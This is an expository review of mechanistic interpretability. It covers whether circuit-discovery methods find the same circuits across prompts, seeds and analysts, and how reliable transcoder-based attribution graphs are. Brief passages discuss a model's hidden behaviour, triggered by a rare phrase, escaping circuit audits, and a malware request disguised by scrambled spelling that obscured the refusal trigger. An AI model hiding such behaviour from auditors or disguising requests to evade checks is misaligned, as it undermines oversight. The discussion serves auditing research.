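Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for a task whose rule never changes. The input is a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and the model has to predict D. In the actual prompts, the repeated part is five tokens long, and ten unrelated tokens separate the two copies. The words are random, so their meaning doesn't help.

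The researchers varied how common the words in the prompts were. They counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the training text for the Pythia models, and grouped tokens into four bands, from rare to common. All the tokens in a prompt came from one band, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. A control condition mixed the four bands according to how often each word naturally occurs. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

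Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts. There were still some signs of specialization. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common ones.

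The circuits also worked on each other's bands. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit was right on average on 88% of prompts from its own band and 86% of prompts from the other conditions. However, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others, which is plausible. Someone who had only a common-word circuit would still make wrong predictions about many rare-word prompts, since the full model gets at least 92.9% right in every band.

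The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from the edges that the circuits share. The edges found in all five conditions aren't enough by themselves, and in Pythia-1.4B they keep only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This larger shared core contains the attention heads we would expect for copying, including previous token heads and induction heads like those in the IOI circuit. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, a shared core also did almost as well as the full circuits. The circuits from common words transferred better in four of the five models in that experiment, so the asymmetry in the copying task probably isn't a general effect of rare words.

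Another result is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues call an edge "band-specific" if it is found in a single condition, and report that adding these edges to the strictest core helps all bands almost equally. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain is 75.6 points on the edges' own band and 73.3 on the others. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the gap between the strictest core and the full circuit to two decimal places. Elsewhere in the paper, such edges contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, not only the band-specific ones. If so, it measures again how well whole circuits transfer, and doesn't show what the edges from a single band do.

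The researchers also ran interchange interventions. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and using prompts from different bands changed this by at most 0.4 points. But they report these figures for the layer where the swap worked best, which was at or near the end of the network in most of the models. By then the model may have almost finished computing its answer, so the swap would succeed however the model had found it. The test shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but is weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

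The model reaches its answer later for rare words, after 78% to 90% of its layers instead of 61% to 72%, and nobody knows why. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so it would miss two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions. "The same computation" here therefore means the same rule and largely the same components, not identical processing.

### Why keeping extra edges inflates the score

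A circuit's score depends on what happens to the edges that the search didn't select. An edge-level test ablates all of them. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. If ten components each send their output to 30 later ones, and the search selects one outgoing edge from each of the ten, an edge-level test keeps 10 edges and a source-level test keeps 300.

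In Pythia-1.4B, the core edges (those found in all five conditions) scored about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, a difference of 85 points. The smallest difference was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. The core's 97% is higher than the 88% that the full circuits scored in edge-level tests, although the core is only part of those circuits. The extra edges included in the source-level test must therefore account for much of the core's score there.

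Source-level tests are a poor way to compare wirings because many sets of edges that pass through the right components will score well, whether or not those edges could do the task alone. The IOI circuit's original faithfulness test has a similar limitation because it kept or ablated whole heads.

### A control with two real mechanisms

A test that can't detect differences would make all circuits look equivalent. To check that the test could detect them, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. If a prompt begins with one cue token, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. If it begins with the other cue, the model has to look up the last token in a table it memorized during training and ignore the tokens in between.

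Seven of the ten transformers learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke the copying rule but not the memorized one, and ablating the MLPs did the opposite. So the researchers knew before searching for circuits that the two rules depended on different parts.

The usual procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were right only 58% of the time on the other rule, where guessing would give 50%.

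This is good evidence that the transfer test can find a real difference, but this one was easy to detect because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms that run through the same heads would be harder to tell apart. For example, GPT-2's name mover head 9.9 seems to use different signals depending on the order of the names.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

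Transfer tests compare circuits within one model. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without specifying the algorithm either one runs. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those models, so Sun and Toneva create a sample by altering parts of model A outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then test whether A's activations are more similar to those of an altered version or of model B. If A and B run the same algorithm, B should be the closer match about half the time. The final score ranges from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the two models can't be told apart in this way.

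They tested the method on six handwritten algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects partial similarity. On the IOI task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

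The method can't determine which circuit is right, because the researcher needs a circuit to decide which parts of the model are safe to alter. If two circuits fit the same model, the researcher could alter it differently depending on which one they use, and possibly reach a different conclusion.

### Thousands of analyses of one task

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Mahale varied the analysis instead of the words in the prompts. The motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale argues that a circuit is poor evidence of that logic if a second competent analyst would report something incompatible.

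The study used the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It combined published choices of search objective, ablation, altered prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed into 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

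Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41.1% of circuits), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Standardizing the evaluation metric reduced the rate of differing statements more than standardizing any other choice, but only to 59.4%. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the statements still named different layers 27.1% of the time.

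The next table keeps size in the statement and compares circuits with equal numbers of edges.

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Pairs that disagree | Random pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34% to 58% | 64% to 73% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | 692 | 51% to 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of these equal-size comparisons and random circuits disagreed in 42.3%, so the searches pick up something about the model. The advantage comes entirely from circuits with up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits agree because they touch nearly every head and MLP layer, so they almost always get the same statement.

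### Does this refute equivalence?

Mahale argues that the circuits can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because they don't succeed and fail on the same prompts. The evidence is a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015.

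However, many of these circuits can't do the task. Average accuracy was as low as 51%, apparently for the smallest circuits, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. A third of all the circuits have only ten edges, and these account for about 87% of the disagreements in the equal-size comparison. We wouldn't expect two circuits that perform at chance to agree, so their disagreement isn't evidence about circuits that work. The ten-edge circuits may have survived because more than half of the 7,561 circuits were selected with a metric called comprehensiveness, which rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates. Comprehensiveness normally measures how much performance drops when something is removed, so a circuit could pass without being able to produce the answer.

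At the other end, average accuracy reached 95%, where kappa is hard to interpret because errors are rare. Suppose two circuits each get five of 100 prompts wrong. If their errors are unrelated, we expect them to agree on 90.5% of prompts. If they share no errors, they agree on 90 prompts and kappa is −0.05. If they share one, they agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16. One shared error is therefore enough to move agreement from below chance to clearly above it. Combining many pairs makes kappa steadier, but it still depends on a few errors per circuit, which could come from prompts where the right name scores only slightly higher than another name.

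Mahale's random seeds determine which prompts each analysis uses, and the preprint doesn't state whether all the circuits were tested on the same prompts when their agreement was measured. If they weren't, kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits.

The same calculation weakens one of the arguments for equivalence. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, where average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The circuits therefore agreed about as often as we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Neither study shows that different circuits make the same mistakes, so the case for one copying mechanism depends on the shared core and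 on transfer between bands.

Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges. This figure is low partly because many pairs differ greatly in size. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a ten-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes. Circuit size also weakens the contradiction between "early layers" and "late layers". The 2,692 largest circuits all received the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed" given their size and number. A 10,000-edge circuit is spread across most of the model, so this label may depend more on the labelling rule than on where the computation happens.

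The search methods could matter too. Mahale used methods from the EAP family. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits were right on 88% to 96% of prompts in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size were right on 2% to 15%.

The preprint shows that an analyst using published settings can get a very different explanation from another analyst's, but it doesn't refute equivalence among circuits that do the task well. The circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges are the most troubling, because about half of those pairs disagree and size alone can't explain it. If these circuits perform well, researchers have a real dispute about where GPT-2 does the task. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

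### What different uses require

Someone who wants to predict a model's outputs can use any circuit that predicts them correctly on the prompts of interest, even if another circuit would do as well. Those prompts may differ from the ones used to find the circuit. In the "apple" example, a circuit with only the context pathway predicts the meaning correctly for all four phrases. Pythia-1.4B's common-word circuits would be a worse choice for predicting outputs on rare words.

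Editing a behaviour requires knowing more about the model. Strengthening one pathway may be enough to make the model favour the company in "Apple pie", but stopping it from favouring the company in "Apple shares fell" requires removing both the context pathway and the capital-letter pathway. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, makes the general point that mechanisms that fit the same evidence can predict different effects from the same change. An editor also has to check what else the affected parts do, which a circuit for one task can't show.

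Evidence for a regulator has to be something that another analyst can reproduce. Mahale proposes a rule for this. The provider lists the defensible settings, runs the analysis under all of them, and uses a published program to turn each circuit into a statement. The evidence is acceptable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, the share has to be at least 80%, and the IOI circuits reached 41.1%. Even a version of the statement with only two possible values, intended for a person affected by a decision, reached just 72.9%.

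The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which settings are best. But it measures agreement, and analysts who share a mistaken method can agree on a false statement. Vague statements also pass more easily, and a program that always outputs "the model compares the names" would score 100%. Conversely, a statement about layers could fail even if every circuit runs the same algorithm. A regulator would therefore also need to decide what the statement must describe.

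Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a disagreement that peer review didn't settle. Two published studies gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn the operations of a mathematical group, such as combining rotations. A third found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers collect replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines for auditors. They also warn that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is.

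Ruling out a hidden behaviour is the most demanding use of a circuit explanation, because the claim covers every pathway in the model and every input that could activate one. A harmless circuit may explain the model's ordinary answers while another pathway responds only to a rare phrase. Even if many analysts found the same circuit, that wouldn't rule out the other pathway, since they could all have used prompts without the phrase.

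Some standards for good explanations make rare hidden behaviour harder to detect. For models that make similar predictions, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recommends that explanations differ when the models' internal mechanisms differ, but stay the same when two models use one mechanism on ordinary inputs and differ only on unusual ones. This is reasonable for explaining an ordinary prediction, but it means that a model with a rare hidden behaviour should get the same explanation as a model without it.

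### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider that it may not matter if several explanations fit. On a pragmatic view, which they trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, an explanation is good if it serves its purpose, such as helping people predict or control the model. They interpret part of the defence of Distributed Alignment Search as taking this view.

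The opposing view is that people want explanations so they can understand the model, and incompatible explanations leave them not knowing how it works. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent account, though that preference doesn't prove that such an account exists. But if two explanations describe a network as computing different intermediate steps, at least one of them is wrong about those steps, even if both are useful.

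Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to single out one explanation, because choosing the simplest candidate would mean rejecting a completely different one for having one extra node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or testing it against several complementary criteria. They also say a unique explanation may be unattainable, and compare the situation to classical mechanics.

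Physicists can describe a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ in two ways. The Lagrangian formulation uses position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{x}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \;\Rightarrow\; m\ddot{x} = -kx.$$

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum $p$, and starts from their sum:

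$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \dot{x} = \frac{p}{m},\quad \dot{p} = -kx \;\Rightarrow\; m\ddot{x} = -kx.$$

The two predict the same motion, so no measurement of the spring can favour one over the other. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination, meaning that the evidence supports rival theories equally well.

Physicists can translate between the two formulations, much as interpretability researchers might translate between a circuit of neurons and a circuit of features that describe the same computation. The comparison fits less well when two circuits use different parts of a network, because a researcher can intervene inside the network to tell them apart.

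Bayat Makou and colleagues draw a comparison with degeneracy in biology, where structurally different elements can perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. The organism uses all of them, so no single triplet is the true one. If a language model likewise has several pathways for one task, the complete explanation would include them all.

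But circuits can also differ because the search is unstable, or because many subsets of one mechanism pass the same test. Bayat Makou and colleagues have evidence for both and say they haven't shown separate pathways inside the model. One of their results counts against fully separate pathways for copying. When they removed any one of the 75 circuits and kept everything else, the model got at most one of 225 prompts right. A second, independent pathway should have preserved the correct answers. Researchers could test whether the circuits are partly independent by leaving the shared core in place and removing only the edges that differ, from one circuit at a time and then from several together.

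## Are circuits built from learned features any more certain?

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them often doesn't show what information its parts carry. Many recent circuits connect learned features instead. If these features were the model's own units of computation, two researchers should find the same ones, and they might then agree on the circuit. But researchers get the features by training a second network, and that training problem also has several possible solutions.

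### Superposition

Single neurons would be the obvious units, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across several of them. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

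To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and set negative results to 0. When only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, their readings are each ½ because they interfere. The scheme works well if few concepts are present at once. The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so looking at it alone would be confusing.

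### Autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers try to recover such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on a model's activations. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

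Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, simply keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore offers an account of what the layer does with its activations, rather than only of what they contain. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

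### How an attribution graph is built

The best-known feature circuits are the attribution graphs of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}} a^{k}.$$

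Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

1. Replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's features, which gives a "replacement model".
2. Add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to whatever the features failed to reconstruct on this prompt.
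3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at the values they had in the original model, so that features affect each other linearly.
4. Draw an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ with strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight between them. The edges into $t$ add up to its input before the threshold.
5. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph had explained.
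6. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

Without the second and third steps, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The error terms make the match exact, but they would do so for any set of features. For example, if an MLP layer outputs 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. If bad features supply 2, the error term is 8, and the total is still 10.

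### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a second pathway, a shortcut from Dallas towards Austin that doesn't go through Texas.

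A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the features for saying a capital barely changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also found features for planned rhymes. The model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Steering those features towards another word changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

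Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

### How much the interventions confirm

The "Sacramento" result is good evidence because it concerns the original model's output. Many of the other checks are easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention will almost always confirm a direct edge between two features, since both use the same fixed weights and frozen attention. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third.

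Those predictions hold up moderately well. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later (1 means the same direction), but they diverged considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. These tests can confirm the broad direction of an effect, but the graphs make much finer predictions.

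Freezing attention also leaves a large gap in the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it can't show why the model attended there. A graph like this would miss much of the IOI circuit for the same reason, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

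Error terms can hide other mechanisms. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they miss cases where the model answers because something has suppressed a feature that would have stopped it.

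### A different seed gives different features

Even a graph with no error terms would depend on which features training happened to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a counterpart in the other, first by encoder direction and then separately by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

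The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Those trained on Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features each and shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

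Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart responded to characters inside longer words. So we can't dismiss unshared features as noise. A graph built from one SAE could contain a clearly labelled step that a graph built from another lacks.

The disagreement may be less serious if the two SAEs divide the same space along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features cluster in small subspaces that recur between seeds (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). Two graphs could then show the same subspace as important but split it into different features.

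Ghosh and colleagues also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features closely matched features in the larger-data SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features under certain conditions, one of which is that the features are identifiable. More data alone can't guarantee identifiability, because several sets of features might minimize the training objective equally well.

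### Splitting and absorption

Researchers also get different features when they change the size of the dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower features in a large one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Researchers can get round this problem by grouping related features into supernodes, but the grouping depends on their judgement.

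In absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some of the inputs the broad one should cover. An invented example shows why training encourages this. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when a word starts with A, and the second is 1 when the word is "apple". Then "apple" produces (1, 1) and other A-words produce (1, 0).

- One dictionary has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both must be active on "apple".
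- Another has the features (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only the second is active on "apple", and the "starts with A" feature goes silent there.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because it uses fewer active features. If we used it to trace how the model identifies a word's first letter, "ant" and "apple" would appear to use different features, even if the model uses the same direction for both. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case from earlier research, in which a feature for "lion" stops a "starts with L" feature from activating, though they doubt that absorption explains most of the differences between their seeds.

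### Readable features without training

Researchers often judge features by how easily they can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where else the feature was active.

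In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so the good scores depended on each word having a consistent vector. The overlap may arise because text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves that structure. A feature that responds neatly to "apple" could therefore come from the text and not from anything the model learned.

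The features did differ in other ways. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which would fit more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The gap in scores was also larger in small models. Heap and colleagues show that a readable label is weak evidence, but their findings don't undermine a result like "Sacramento", because a model with random weights has no knowledge of capitals to redirect.

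### The right output by a different route

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs through a calculation the layer doesn't perform. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness and demonstrates it with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

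The inputs are mostly zeros, and a transcoder normally learns the two ReLU features for each number. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$. The layer has no such feature, since it treats each number separately. The extra feature helped because it let the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three.

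We can see the consequences in a version with three nonnegative inputs and weights chosen for simplicity. One feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, adds its value to all three outputs. Three other features each affect one output. For example, the feature for the first output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$.

| Input | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), common in training | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
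| (1, 1, 1), repeated in training | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0), new | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The transcoder is exact on the first two inputs and wrong on the third. An attribution graph for (1, 1, 1) would show one feature producing all three outputs, and the transcoder's score on its training inputs would not reveal the mistake.

The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, does reveal it. At (1, 1, 1), the two Jacobians are

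$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output depends only on its own input in the layer, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective, and the false feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He presents this as an informal note that deserves low confidence. He also warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and that a perfect match may be undesirable in a real model, where superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that don't correspond to any mechanism.

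An ordinary transcoder must reproduce the true output after every layer, which limits how wrong its circuits can be. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because an early feature can write directly to later layers and skip the steps between. In a toy model of Boolean logic, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that these transcoders rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step circuits.

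Ameisen and colleagues found what may be a real example. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a path through seven Copenhagen features, and its Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph placed the Copenhagen features in the first layer and showed no reinforcement. They acknowledge that if the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful. So graphs built from two dictionaries can differ on the same prompt, and the simpler graph may be wrong.

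### Going back to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems, because the model itself defines them. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for verb agreement that were about as small as SAE circuits. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they used an MLP layer's output, which mixes the layer's neurons together. Using individual neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

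A neuron circuit needs no second network, so it has no error terms and doesn't depend on that network's training seed. But researchers still have to choose which neurons to include, and different methods of estimating the neurons' effects rank them differently. In Yavuz's experiments, separate groups of neurons could each flip the same answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest that the most reliable transcoder features mostly correspond to single neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. They then trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

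| Features in each transcoder | Found with both seeds | Share of these that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 67% |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's Jacobian: the similarity was about 0.3 for all features, about the same for neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the rest. A similarity of 0.3 is far from a perfect match, but given Olah's point about superposition, we can't attribute the whole shortfall to unfaithfulness.

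These results make neurons look better than many researchers had assumed, but neurons can't replace every learned feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons have clear meanings mainly when they are strongly active. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Nobody knows whether the model uses such phrase features or whether they are only convenient for the transcoder. Some of the instability may come from poor training, because many features in the TopK transcoders that didn't match neurons had stayed close to their random starting values.

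Ameisen and colleagues found that, as replacements for the MLP layers, transcoders imitated the original model better than neurons with weak activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the same thing at first, but after they trained a single linear correction to the neurons' output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Accurate reconstruction is therefore an unreliable guide to which units the model's behaviour depends on.

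### Comparing whole feature circuits

Stable features would not by themselves make a circuit unique, because different selections of them could still produce the same answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues called the uniqueness of feature circuits an open question. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) offers partial evidence from graphs that trace how a model represents concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, which the paper takes as a sign of a common core. However, it compares graphs across prompts, not across seeds, so a different dictionary of features could still give a different core.

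A more direct test would be to train several transcoders from different seeds and build a graph with each for the same prompt. Comparing the feature labels wouldn't be enough, since two transcoders may divide the same subspace differently. For the Dallas prompt, researchers could swap each graph's Texas features for its California features in the original model and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento" every time. They could then suppress one graph's Texas features and measure whether the other graph's Texas features weaken too. If those features weaken, the two graphs probably describe the same step using different features. If they stay active and still support "Austin", the model may have two separate routes, with each graph showing one of them.

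## Can the true circuit be known by construction or by proof?

Researchers have much the same doubt about circuits made of features or neurons as about circuits made of attention heads. In response, they have built networks around known circuits and checked whether search methods find them. They have also trained networks to be easier to read, proved that circuits match their networks over whole ranges of inputs, and made the tests for circuits stricter.

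### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler used to make the planted circuits that Shi and colleagues tested. It compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns an operation that changes each token's value separately into an MLP layer, and one that selects some positions and averages their values into an attention head.

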